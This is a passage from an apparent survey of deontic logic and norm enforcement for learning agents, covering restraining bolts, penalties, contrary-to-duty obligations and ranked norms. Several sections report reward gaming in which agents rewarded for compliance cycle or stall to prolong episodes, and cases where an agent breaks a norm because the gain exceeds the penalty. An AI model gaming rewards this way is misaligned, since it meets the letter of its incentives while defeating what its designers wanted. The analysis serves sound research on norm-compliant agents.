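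A plan with several steps is harder to assess, because what the agent can achieve now depends on what she does later. Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor invites to review a book. The best outcome, worth 10, is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off, which is worth 0. Declining and leaving the review to someone less competent is worth 5. Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because he could then write the review, while actualists hold that he ought to decline, because he would not write it.

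The choice between possibilism and actualism also arises in enforcement. The shield at the fork is possibilist because it assumes that the merchant will act as safely as possible after the action it assesses. If she is likely to dawdle, the shield underestimates her risk. ProbGuard is closer to actualism because it predicts what an agent will probably do.

Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, add step-by-step time and obligation to STIT and prove that a program can decide which of the resulting formulas are valid. They use this logic for legal notions such as a duty that persists until someone fulfils it.

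### Naming actions in the situation calculus

Actions in STIT have no names. Claßen and Delgrande point out in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus* that STIT describes actions only by their effects, which makes norms about complex actions hard to state. They instead use the situation calculus, a logic in which each action has a name and a situation is the sequence of actions that led to it.

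Their rules have the form δ ⇒ γ, meaning that an agent committed to doing δ ought to do γ. An action can also have "aspects" that describe how the agent performs it, so close(door; {gently}) is a more specific action than close(door; {}). One example has two rules about table manners:

eat(x; {}) ⇒ eat(x; {¬hands})

eat(pizza; {}) ⇒ eat(pizza; {hands})

One should generally not eat with one's hands, but one should eat pizza with them. Nobody can eat pizza and obey both rules, so the method treats the pizza rule as the more specific one. An action has rank 0 if it obeys both rules, rank 1 if it breaks only the general rule, and rank 2 if it breaks the pizza rule.

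| Rank | Actions |
|---|---|
| 0 | Doing something other than eating; eating other food without hands |
| 1 | Eating pizza with hands; eating other food with hands |
| 2 | Eating pizza without hands |

Claßen and Delgrande list eating other food with hands at rank 2, but their definitions give it rank 1, because eating other food cannot break a rule about pizza. For someone who has already chosen a dish, the lowest-ranked option is the right way to eat it. The ranking makes less sense across dishes, because eating pizza properly ranks no better than eating steak with one's hands, and an agent free to choose would avoid pizza altogether. Claßen and Delgrande acknowledge that the agent would avoid pizza and attribute this to their ranking method, which logicians designed for reasoning about what is normal rather than what is right.

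The ranks of successive actions add up, so later good behavior never cancels a bad act. Claßen and Delgrande show how to store the total as an ordinary number in the agent's model, so that standard planning software can minimize it.

*Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions*, a later paper by Claßen and Delgrande, replaces the tree of possible situations with single traces that record the next action at each moment. It defines an action δ as forbidden when [δ]V is true. V means "a violation has occurred", and [δ]V means that V holds after every execution of δ. The rule against drinking while driving becomes driving → [drink]V.

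Under this definition, [drink]V is automatically true on any trace where the driver's next action is something other than drinking, whatever the law is. Permission to drink is the negation, ¬[drink]V, so it is true only on traces where she drinks. Governatori had objected to reading permission as "eventually" for much the same reason. A prohibition can still be derived from the agent's whole theory, which has to make [drink]V true on every trace where she is driving, including those where she drinks. A permission cannot be derived this way unless she drinks on every trace.

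Claßen and Delgrande note that moving from a tree to traces loses expressive power. Denying that the merchant stays away from the market after every sequence of actions means that she can reach it in the version with a tree, but that she will reach it in the version with traces. They argue that this matters little for planning, because planning usually concerns what will be true after a given course of action, and both versions give the same answer to that question.

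## Rewarding compliance or penalising violation

A shield enforces a norm by removing available actions. An engineer can instead leave every action available and change the rewards so that a learning agent gets more reward by complying. This requires no model of the environment, because the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring more reward. The engineer still has to choose between rewarding compliance and penalising violations, which lead to very different behaviour when norms are conditional.

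### The restraining bolt

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) takes its idea from a device in *Star Wars* that keeps droids obedient. In the paper, a restraining bolt is a set of LTLf formulas, each with its own reward. An automaton tracks each formula, and the agent's state includes the state of every automaton, as in the product that shields use. At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward, plus the reward of every formula that is true of the trace so far.

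The agent and the bolt can use different sensors. In one experiment, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party but cannot tell the guests apart or remember whom it has served. The bolt receives the guests' identities, their ages and what each has been given. Its formula requires that every guest get one drink and one snack, and that no minor get alcohol. The robot sees only the automaton's state, yet it learned to serve two guests correctly after about a minute of simulation. De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee that an agent will comply, even after training, because a formula may require something the agent cannot do.

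Formulas like the robot's describe a task to finish. In these experiments an episode (one practice run) ends as soon as the formula becomes true, so the agent cannot keep collecting the reward. A conditional norm has no such finishing point. The ban on cutting wood, G(at_tree → ¬extract), is true from the start and stays true until the merchant cuts a tree. If the episode ended when the formula became true, it would last one step. If it continues, she receives the reward at every step, even with no tree in sight, so a longer episode earns her more. When Neufeld and colleagues tried restraining bolts with compliance specifications, their agents moved in cycles to prolong the episode.

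### An example in which no reward works

To show how this happens, Neufeld and colleagues use a small map with one dangerous cell, one rock and one tree. The merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each resource she unloads at the market. The bolt pays her r points per step for complying with the ban on cutting wood. She starts in the dangerous cell, under attack, and has three policies to choose from:

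- **Obey:** she fights her way out, extracts ore at step 2 and sells it at step 10.
- **Violate:** she does the same, but also cuts wood at step 4 and sells both.
- **Stall:** she keeps trying to escape, which never works, until she reaches the maximum damage after 15 attempts and loses 50 points.

With discount factor γ, the policies have these values:

Obey: 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹)

Violate: 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴

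Stall: r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵

Obeying is better than violating when rγ⁴ > 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰, or equivalently r > 50 + 100γ⁶. With γ = 0.9, r must be above about 103.14.

Obeying beats stalling when the income from the ore, together with the damage she avoids, is worth more than five extra steps of reward:

50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵ > r(γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴).

With γ = 0.9, the left side is 85.66 and the right side is 1.428r, so r must be below 59.99. No reward satisfies both conditions.

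Lowering the discount factor γ to 0.8 would help, because any reward between 76.21 and 123.28 would then make obeying the best policy. But a sale ten steps away would count for 11% of its value instead of 35%, which would change how the merchant plans everything else. Neufeld and colleagues point out that the engineer may already have tuned γ for the agent's main task.

The published calculation assumes that the merchant loses only one step's reward for a violation. Under the formula as written, she would lose the reward from step 4 onwards, because G(at_tree → ¬extract) stays false for the rest of the episode once she has cut a tree. The lower bound would then fall to 22.01, and a reward of 40 would make obeying the best of the three policies. The example therefore describes a bolt whose automaton recovers after each violation. The incentive to stall exists either way, and if she could hold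 out for more than 50 attempts instead of 15, the upper bound would fall below 22.01 and no reward would make obeying the best policy.

A possible remedy is already in De Giacomo and colleagues' original design, where a formula can refer to a special fact, Done, so that the bolt gives its reward only at the end of the episode. Stalling then only delays the reward, so r has no upper bound, although its lower bound in the example rises to about 194. The drawback is that the reward is all or nothing, so a merchant who has cut one tree has already lost it and has no reason to spare the next.

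### Charging for violations

The normative restraining bolt of Neufeld and colleagues instead attaches a penalty to each violation specification, here F(at_tree ∧ extract), and gives no reward for compliance. A norm that nobody has triggered therefore does not affect the merchant's total. In the example, the three values become 75.37 for obeying, 143.04 − 0.6561r for violating and −10.29 for stalling. The table compares the two schemes with γ = 0.9.

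| Policy | Reward of 50 per step | Reward of 110 per step | Penalty of 50 | Penalty of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 401.03 | 791.82 | 75.37 | **75.37** |
| Violate | **435.90** | 787.32 | **110.24** | 70.87 |
| Stall | 386.76 | **863.23** | −10.29 | −10.29 |

The lower bound is still 103.14, because the merchant loses rγ⁴ for the violation under either scheme. There is no longer an upper bound, because stalling earns her nothing however large r is.

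This works because the map has a route to the market that complies with the norm. In a later experiment, Neufeld and colleagues used a map on which every route passes through a dangerous cell. With only a ban on dangerous cells in force, the merchant complied by circling near her home until time ran out, instead of completing her task. An engineer who wanted her to make the journey anyway would again need an upper bound on the penalty, low enough for the journey to be worthwhile.

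### Resetting the automaton

A violation specification begins with F, so once it becomes true it stays true. After the merchant cuts one tree, the automaton remains in its accepting state whatever she does, and the bolt would penalise her at every later step. Cutting a second tree would not increase the penalty, and she would have a reason to end the episode quickly.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. When it reaches the accepting state, the bolt applies the penalty once and returns the automaton to an earlier state so that it can detect another violation. Their 2025 paper includes the reset in the definition of the product.

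For punctual and achievement obligations, the automaton returns to its initial state. A merchant who misses the market at sunset is penalised once, and the automaton stays in the "not due" state until she is next at home.

A maintenance obligation needs a different reset because it can remain in force after a violation. Suppose the bank customer with the 30-day duty to keep a positive balance has no money in the account from day 10 to day 14. The automaton leaves its initial state only when someone opens an account. If it returned there on day 10, the customer could leave the account empty for the remaining 20 days without another penalty. Neufeld and colleagues instead return it to "due", the state it was in just before the violation. The customer then incurs a penalty for each of the five days the account is empty. The same reset would be wrong for the market norm, because the automaton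 would return to "due" after dark and penalise the merchant at every moment of the night.

The reset for maintenance obligations goes wrong at the beginning and end of the period. If the customer opens the account with no money in it, the violation occurs at the moment the duty arises. The automaton then returns to its previous state, "not due", and no longer registers the duty. If the balance is zero on day 30, the automaton returns to "due" just as the deadline passes, and it can keep charging for later days when the customer has no duty. An engineer can correct both errors by sending the automaton to the state it would have reached if the balance had been positive, which is "due" in the first case and "not due" in the second.

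With resets, the expected penalty for a norm is r times the expected number of violations, with later violations discounted. If γ = 0.9, two violations ten steps from now count as 2 · 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.70 of a violation now, so the merchant would prefer them to a single immediate violation.

### Anderson's reduction

Neufeld and colleagues trace their approach to Anderson's definition of obligation, which the logician Alan Ross Anderson published in 1958 with a sanction, s, in place of the fact viol:

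Op = □(¬p → s).

Here □ means "necessarily". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anderson first read s as something like "the sanction has been invoked" or "there is a liability to sanction". He added the axiom ¬□s, which states that the sanction is not inevitable. *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems* (Lokhorst, 2008) analyses a 1967 version in which V stands for "the violation" or "the bad thing". That version also replaces the ordinary "if … then" with relevant implication, a stricter conditional whose two parts must have something to do with each other.

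The normative restraining bolt comes closer to Anderson's "necessarily" than an LTL formula can, because its reward function assigns a penalty to every violating step the model allows, including steps the agent never takes. The merchant who always wears a hat is therefore not obliged to wear one, since there is no penalty for going bareheaded. The ban on cutting trees still applies to a merchant who has never cut one, because she would receive the penalty r if she did.

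The bolt also differs from Anderson's definition by giving each norm its own penalty instead of using a single s. An engineer can therefore penalise a second offence on top of the first, which is useful for duties that arise from violations. The bolt also works where Anderson's axiom fails. If the game forces the merchant through a dangerous cell, she cannot avoid the penalty, but she can still keep her total penalty as low as possible.

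Philosophers have doubted whether Anderson's definition explains what an obligation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if "liable to sanction" means that punishing the offender is permissible, the definition already contains the idea of permission. This circularity is not a problem for the bolt, because the engineer decides what is obligatory before choosing any penalties.

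### Penalties as prices

Treating norms as penalties seems to turn them into prices. If the merchant gains more from breaking a norm than the penalty r, her best policy is to break it and pay. A penalty of 110 stops her from cutting wood when the market pays 100 for each resource. If the market pays 200, the penalty would have to exceed 50 + 200γ⁶, or 156.29, to stop her, so at 110 she cuts the wood. She would behave the same way if cutting wood were legal and a permit cost 110.

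People can treat a penalty as a price. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini studied day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. After the researchers introduced a fine, significantly more parents came late, and the number did not fall when the fine was removed. They suggest that a penalty can change what people know about their situation. A fine might, for example, lead parents to regard lateness as a service they can buy. A penalty cannot make the merchant violate the rule more often in this way, because it is the only thing that deters her, and raising it never makes a violation more attractive to her. But if the penalty is too low, nothing else will stop her from breaking the rule.

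Migotti (2015), in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost*, argues that penalties are not prices. He rejects the argument that, because both attach costs to actions, they are equivalent in practice. A customer who pays for wood has done nothing wrong, but someone who pays a fine for cutting it has. With a bolt, an observer can still tell the two apart, because the automaton records a violation when the merchant cuts wood and would record none if she bought a permit. The distinction does not influence the merchant, who learns only from the total reward.

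The usual reply to the objection is that an engineer can set the penalties high enough. If the environment has finitely many states and actions, and later rewards count for less, some finite penalty is enough to make avoiding violations the agent's first priority. This is because the agent has only finitely many fixed policies, and none can earn unlimited reward. Neufeld and colleagues warn that small penalties will probably not outweigh the main task, and give a method for computing large enough ones from a priority ranking of the norms. If rewards have no upper limit, no penalty is certain to be large enough, so Alcaraz keeps violations separate from reward.

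A penalty that is high enough in one environment may be too low in another, as the change in market prices shows. Discounting also weakens a delayed penalty. If the merchant can gain 50 points now by doing something that will make her late at sunset, 20 steps away, the penalty for lateness must exceed 50/0.9²⁰, or about 411, to deter her.

Uncertainty also raises the penalty needed. When the merchant is at the fork with four attempts left before sunset, taking the long road adds 0.2916 to her risk of arriving late. If the extra wood along it is worth 30 points, the penalty for arriving late must exceed about 103 points to keep her off that road, even without discounting. A shield with a limit of 0.1 blocks the road however much the wood is worth.

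Even when a penalty makes compliance optimal, an agent may fail to learn the optimal policy. *NormGym* (2026) tested agents that used deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action. The agents were not told the norm they had to follow. They earned 10 points for each advance towards their goal and lost 20 for violating the norm and 5 for a collision. The table gives results on a layout the agents had seen in training.

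| Network | Penalties | Completed the task | Completed it while complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | No | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| Multilayer perceptron | Yes | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| Convolutional network | No | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| Convolutional network | Yes | 16.0% | 12.7% |

The penalties for violations and collisions stopped most agents from completing the task and hardly increased compliant success. The experiment did not directly test restraining bolts, which give the agent the state of an automaton for each norm. It also added both penalties together, so it does not separate their effects.

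Sometimes an engineer wants an agent to weigh one violation against another. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) uses penalties to rank plans for a self-driving car in high-stakes situations where some non-compliance may be acceptable. Rolling past a stop sign adds 2 penalty points, while entering a road marked "Do not enter" or failing to stop for pedestrians adds 3. Speeding adds between 1 and 3 points, depending on how far the car exceeds the limit. Among plans that break a rule, the planner selects the one with the lowest total, so it would choose rolling past the stop sign over entering the forbidden road.

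## Obligations that arise when another is violated

Many ordinary norms tell people what to do after breaking another norm, and so treat some violations as worse than others. Someone who returns library books late must pay a fine, and someone who has hurt a friend should apologise. Deontic logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations. Each comes into force only when someone violates a primary obligation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they are important because most people neglect their primary duties from time to time, and what they do then still matters.

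Such norms are difficult for temporal logic because a formula sorts traces into only two groups, those where it is true and those where it is false. A contrary-to-duty obligation requires at least three groups, because people may keep the primary obligation, break it but do the next best thing, or do neither.

### Gentle murder

The philosopher James Forrester published the best-known example in 1984. You ought not to kill, but if you do kill, you ought to kill gently. Robinson (2010), in *Reply to “Forrester's Paradox”*, restates it as two rules about Smith and Jones, from which Forrester claimed to derive a contradiction in standard deontic logic. A simple version of the derivation is:

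1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him gently.
3. Smith murders Jones.
4. From 2 and 3, Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
5. Smith cannot murder Jones gently without murdering him, and in standard deontic logic, whatever follows from something obligatory is obligatory too. So Smith ought to murder Jones, which contradicts step 1.

The philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda called this "the deepest paradox of deontic logic". Joaquin replies in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* that it is ill-formulated.

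Roderick Chisholm raised a similar puzzle in 1963. A man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. These four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the obvious ways of writing them in standard deontic logic all fail. One implies that he both ought and ought not to tell his neighbours, and the others make one sentence follow from another. Saint-Croix and Thomason's *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts* says that nobody has found a definitive solution because the puzzle combines several separate problems.

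### How the duty to be gentle disappears

Temporal logic avoids the contradiction but loses one of the two rules. The ban on killing has the compliance specification G ¬kill, and the duty to kill gently has G(kill → gentle). Together they give

G ¬kill ∧ G(kill → gentle) ≡ G ¬kill.

If nobody ever kills, "kill → gentle" is automatically true at every moment, so the duty to kill gently adds nothing to the ban. If somebody does kill, the whole formula is false, however gentle the killing. An agent that could no longer avoid killing would therefore get no guidance from the formula.

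Chisholm's rules have the same problem. The only way to comply with all three is both to go and to tell the neighbours, so the rule for a man who stays at home has no effect.

### Full and weak compliance

In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues defined two standards of compliance that an engineer might use for such sets of norms. A trace is fully compliant if it complies with every obligation in the set. It is weakly compliant if, for every obligation O(p|q) that it violates, it complies with another obligation in the set that applies exactly when q is true and p is false. Someone who kills, but always gently, is weakly compliant with Forrester's rules. Every fully compliant trace is also weakly compliant.

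They then proved that each standard makes one of the two obligations redundant, provided that no other obligation conflicts with either:

- Under full compliance, deleting the contrary-to-duty obligation does not change the compliance specification. An agent that always keeps the primary obligation never triggers the other.
- Under weak compliance, deleting the primary obligation does not change the specification. For Forrester's rules, the specification is G(kill → gentle) with or without the ban on killing.

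The result about weak compliance also requires that no other norm depend on the primary obligation being in force, and that the contrary-to-duty obligation have no fallback of its own.

It also requires that the primary obligation not itself be a fallback for another obligation, a condition the paper does not state explicitly. Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss cottage regulations under which there should be no fence. If there is a fence, it should be white, and if there is a fence that is not white, it should be black. A cottage with a white fence is weakly compliant, because its owner obeys the rule that applies when there is a fence. Without the rule about white fences, the cottage would not be weakly compliant, because the rule about black fences applies only to fences that are not white. So the rule about white fences is not redundant, even though the rule about black fences is its fallback.

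The same example shows that weak compliance takes into account only the first compensating rule. A black fence violates the ban on fences and also the rule meant to compensate for that violation, which requires a white fence. The definition therefore groups a black fence with a green one, although the regulations clearly rank black above green.

Weak compliance suits legal rules where a second act makes up for the violation. A reader who returns a book late and pays the fine has settled the matter, and under Governatori's Privacy Act, a firm that destroys illegally collected information has a defence. But killing gently limits the wrong of a murder without making up for it, so, as Neufeld and colleagues point out, the duty to kill gently should not permit murder.

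Pigozzi and van der Torre separate the two kinds partly by time. An obligation to repair a violation has to come after it, while other contrary-to-duty obligations can apply at the same moment. Another cottage regulation bans dogs but requires a warning sign if there is one. The sign should be there for as long as the dog is, but it does not make the dog acceptable. A temporal formula can require the sign at the right moments, but it does not specify whether the sign compensates for having the dog. So an engineer who deletes the primary obligation has to know beforehand that the fallback legally counts as full compensation.

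### The pacifist merchant

Neufeld and colleagues tested both standards in the Merchant game with a set of norms they call "pacifist". The merchant must avoid dangerous areas, but if she is in one, she must negotiate with the bandits by handing over her goods. The map has two dangerous areas. She cannot leave the area around her home without entering the first, but she can avoid the second by giving up some profit.

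A sensible reading of the norms is that the merchant should cross the first area, hand over her goods there, and then avoid the second. Neither specification leads to this behavior. Under full compliance, the algorithm translates the norms into four formulas that together are equivalent to G ¬at_danger. She can satisfy this only by never leaving home.

For weak compliance, Neufeld and colleagues deleted the ban on dangerous areas and ran the algorithm again. The new formula requires the merchant to give up her goods when she is in danger, but does not discourage her from going there. The most profitable route under this formula crosses both dangerous areas, because the game rewards her for gathering goods even if she later gives them away.

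The normative supervisor did produce the sensible route from the same norms. At each step, it uses a theorem prover to check which actions comply, and if none does, it allows the least bad ones. It evaluates each step separately, so her unavoidable violation in the first area does not affect the ban on entering the second. However, running a theorem prover while the agent acts is slow.

Neufeld and colleagues suggested that a future agent could aim for full compliance where possible and settle for weak compliance elsewhere. This would not be enough if the agent applied the two standards to whole traces. Once the merchant has crossed the first area, her trace can no longer be fully compliant, and weak compliance lets her enter the second. The system has to count her violations separately to give her a reason to avoid the second area.

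### Two separate penalties

The normative restraining bolt counts violations in this way. In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues gave the pacifist merchant a penalty for each norm:

| Norm | Violation specification | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid dangerous areas | F at_danger | 5 |
| If attacked in one, hand over your goods | F(at_danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload) | 120 |

They also set the game to make her keep moving towards the market, because otherwise she could have avoided danger by staying near home, as under the full specification. After training, she handed over her goods in the first area and went round the second, although the road through it offered more resources.

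Adding up the penalties for each course of action shows why. Suppose that bandits attack as soon as she enters a dangerous cell, that she deals with them in one step, and that she leaves on the next. The automaton for each norm resets after a violation, so she incurs a penalty of 5 for each of the two steps she spends in the cell, and another 120 if she fights. In the table, which ignores discounting, "full" stands for the formula G ¬at_danger and "weak" for G((at_danger ∧ attack) → unload).

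| What the merchant does | Full | Weak | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids both areas (impossible in this experiment) | true | true | 0 |
| Hands over her goods in the first area, avoids the second | false | true | 10 |
| Enters both and hands over her goods each time | false | true | 20 |
| Fights in the first area, avoids the second | false | false | 130 |
| Enters both, hands over her goods in one and fights in the other | false | false | 140 |
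| Enters both and fights each time | false | false | 260 |

The penalties rank all six outcomes, while each formula divides them into two groups. Each failed attempt to escape would bring her another penalty of 125, so she also has a reason to hand over her goods at once. Neufeld and colleagues note that she would not have avoided the second area without the resets.

The primary obligation can have the smaller penalty because anyone who violates the duty to hand over goods in a dangerous area is also in one, and so incurs both penalties. The penalties also add up in the gentle murder case. If killing carries a penalty of a and killing without gentleness carries a further penalty of b, then the total penalty is 0 for not killing, a for a gentle killing, and a + b for a brutal one. This ranks the three outcomes correctly for any positive a and b.

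The sizes of the penalties matter when an agent has to choose between different numbers of violations. Suppose the penalty is 5 for any murder and a further 120 if it is brutal. One brutal murder then incurs 125 and 24 gentle ones incur 120, so an agent forced to choose between them would commit the 24 gentle murders. If the engineer swapped the numbers, two gentle murders would incur 240 and the agent would prefer one brutal murder. Forrester's rules do not specify how many gentle murders are as bad as a brutal one, but an engineer who chooses penalties has to decide this.

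The penalties also have to outweigh what the merchant gains from each violation. Neufeld and colleagues chose penalties of 5 for entering danger and 120 for failing to hand over her goods by trial and error. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues published an algorithm that calculates the smallest penalties that work. It finds the policies that are best for some choice of penalties, selects the most compliant, and solves for the lowest penalties that make this policy better than the others. For the pacifist merchant, it produced penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, a little over half the values chosen by hand.

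The algorithm normally requires a priority order for the norms, but the order makes no difference here. The merchant can hand over her goods in the first area and avoid the second, which minimizes violations of each norm on this map.

The calculated penalties do not measure how serious the violations are. The penalty for keeping her goods is about 23 times the penalty for entering danger, but nothing in the norms suggests that keeping them is 23 times as bad. The penalty is more likely so large because handing over goods is expensive. She loses their market price, and the game penalises her for unloading anywhere else. If she must hand over her goods in every dangerous area, she already has a reason to avoid the second one, so a small extra penalty is enough.

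### Which duty is now in force

Separate penalties do solve some problems in deontic logic. In some logics that allow exceptions, a fence around the cottage removes the conclusion that there should be no fence. Pigozzi and van der Torre call this the drowning problem, because the logic can then no longer represent the violation or provide a reason for the owner to take the fence down. With separate penalties, the merchant's obligation to avoid danger remains in force when she violates it. She receives a penalty of 5 for every step in a dangerous cell, even after she has handed over her goods, so she has a reason to leave.

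Penalties also distinguish violations from exceptions, which is difficult in the same logics. One version of the cottage regulations requires a fence if the cottage is close to a cliff. A restraining bolt could make this an exception by cancelling the penalty for having a fence. Elsewhere, painting a fence white would avoid a second penalty, but the penalty for having the fence would remain.

However, the temporal logic does not contain the ranking that makes this work. Nothing in F at_danger and F(at_danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload) marks the second formula as a fallback for the first. Outcomes are ranked only when the learning algorithm adds up the penalties. By contrast, in a deontic logic that ranks possible worlds, the ranking determines which obligations are true. Suppose worlds without killing rank best, worlds with gentle killing second, and worlds with brutal killing worst. Then O(gentle|kill)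 is true because killing is gentle in the best worlds where someone kills.

The bolt also provides no way to infer which duty is now in force. When bandits attack the merchant, a reasoner that allows factual detachment can conclude from the conditional norm and the facts that she ought to hand over her goods. The trained agent only estimates that handing them over will bring more reward than fighting. An observer can work out the duty by checking whether the norm's condition is true. This is easy for a single norm but harder if other norms depend on the answer, as section 3 of the Privacy Act depends on a permission.

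Deontic logicians disagree about how this inference should work. Unrestricted factual detachment can produce unwelcome obligations. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man is going to kill his mother, and that fact alone obliges him to kill her gently, even though he could still decide not to kill her. A common remedy is to allow the inference only when the condition is settled and nobody can change it. On this view, a merchant approaching the second dangerous area has no duty yet to hand over her goods, because she can still go round it. The bolt's penalties fit this view, since she can be penalised for keeping her goods only once bandits attack her. However, this timing comes from the formula's condition, not from reasoning about what she can still avoid.

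Alcaraz instead uses a symbolic reasoner to weigh arguments about whether a norm applies in the present context, while the agent learns from experience how to act on the verdict. People can therefore inspect the reasons behind each verdict, which they cannot do when an agent learns from penalties alone. But the reasoner needs the norms in an explicit, structured form, and Alcaraz acknowledges that people often have to write them by hand. The reasons for suspending or reinstating a norm can be even harder to find.

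## Conflicting norms, priorities and changes of norms

Two norms conflict when nobody can comply with both. Suppose every road from the merchant's home to the market passes through a dangerous area. She must reach the market before sunset, and she must also stay out of danger. An engineer who joins the two compliance specifications gets

G ¬at_danger ∧ G(at_home → (at_market R ¬sundown)).

The merchant could satisfy this formula on a map with a safe road, so it is not a contradiction. On this map, however, it is false for every day that lasts until sunset, whether she crosses one dangerous cell and arrives at noon or spends the whole day among bandits and never arrives. Every policy satisfies the formula with probability 0, so an agent that maximises this probability has no reason to prefer one policy over another.

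A small chance of full compliance hardly helps. If a safe path through the forest is open one day in a hundred, the agent will look for it. On the other 99 days it finds the path closed, and from then on all its options are equally good again.

Standard deontic logic also has difficulty with conflicting norms, because it does not allow Op and O(¬p) to be true together. From a single conflict, one can derive that everything is obligatory, a result that Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) call "normative explosion" in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*.

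### Weighing one violation against another

Engineers who plan routes for robots met the problem of conflicting norms early, because a car sometimes has to leave its lane to pass a parked vehicle. Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, attach a reward to each LTL formula and search for the trace with the highest total. The car can then violate the lane formula to satisfy more valuable ones. But each formula earns all of its reward or none, so the merchant would lose as much for entering one dangerous cell as for entering ten. The method also assumes that the robot's moves never fail.

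Kasenberg and Scheutz count violations step by step and allow for chance. Each norm is an LTL formula with a weight w. At every step, the agent chooses an action and which norms to suspend. A suspended norm's automaton skips the step and stays in its current state, and the agent incurs a penalty of w, discounted by γ for each step of delay. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected penalty.

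Their test case is a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean at all times | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are talking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them come to harm | 40,000 |

The robot cannot fully comply even with the cleaning norm, because a person keeps making new messes and the battery needs charging. If the norm were written as a plain LTL formula, the robot would have no reason to clean anything. With a penalty for each time step in which the norm is suspended, the robot cleans for as long as it can, recharges, and starts again.

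In the other scenarios, the norms conflict, and γ = 0.99. In one, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.97 and the penalty for vacuuming is at least 200, so the robot waits. In another, broken glass is on the floor, and the person has a 0.125 chance of walking into it at each step. The penalty for leaving the glass for one step is 1 + 40,000 · 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage.

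In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person about the glass but may have to interrupt a phone call to do so. The expected cost of interrupting is 5 · 0.99 · 0.8 = 3.96, because the call will still be going on with probability 0.8 when the robot arrives. Leaving the glass on the floor forever has a cost of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot gives the warning and never cleans the room.

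This last result depends on the discount factor as much as on the norms. With γ = 0.996, the penalty for a permanent mess would be 250, and the robot would vacuum up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

Their method needs to know the transition probabilities, and its running time and memory grow exponentially with the number of norms. Neufeld and colleagues add that the 2018 paper does not mention permissions or contrary-to-duty obligations. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Scheutz and Little describe the method as the first to deal with norm conflicts. That description is fair for environments with chance, but Tůmová and colleagues had already traded formulas against one another in deterministic ones. Scheutz and Little also concede that the method has no explicit obligations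 or prohibitions and is feasible only in small domains. They mention a later technique that infers the weights from the behaviour of someone who follows the norms, so an engineer does not have to invent values such as 200 and 40,000.

### Ranking norms

People can often say that one norm matters more than another without being able to say how much more. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, also point out that weights for driving rules depend heavily on the scenario and are easy to misinterpret, so they use a strict ranking instead. A planner compares two manoeuvres by how badly they violate the top rule. If they tie, it compares them on the next rule, and so on down the list. This order is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter. If a broken-down vehicle blocks the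 lane, the planner can leave the lane, pass without a collision and return.

Someone still has to decide how to rank the norms. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), one ranking lets a car cross a double white line to avoid a collision. Under another, the car hits an object in its own lane, because swerving could cause an accident for which it would be at fault.

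Sometimes an engineer can turn a ranking back into weights. If there are three norms and nobody can violate any of them more than nine times, weights of 100, 10 and 1 reproduce the ranking exactly, because one violation of the top norm adds 100 to the total and nine violations of each of the others add only 99. The numbers of violations are then the digits of the total. Halder and colleagues do much the same in binary. They round the violation of each rule to one of a fixed number of levels and write these levels one after another as the digits of a single number, which standard software can minimise. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, describes a similar measure in which a rule's weight is 2 to the power of the number of rules below it.

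In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues added rankings to the normative restraining bolt, which penalises a learning agent for each violation. For an ordered normative restraining bolt, the engineer supplies the violation specifications and a strict ranking but no penalties. Each norm becomes a separate objective, whose value is the expected number of violations, with later ones discounted. The ranking then picks out a policy in stages:

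1. Keep the policies with the fewest expected violations of the top norm.
2. Among those, keep the ones with the fewest expected violations of the next norm, and continue down the ranking.
3. Among the policies that remain, choose the one that earns most in the main task.

The agent still learns from a single total of rewards and penalties, so the penalties have to make this policy optimal. The algorithm that calculated the pacifist merchant's penalties calculates these too. It selects the best candidate policy according to the ranking, then solves a linear program for the smallest penalties that make that policy optimal. Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy optimal under these penalties respects the ranking.

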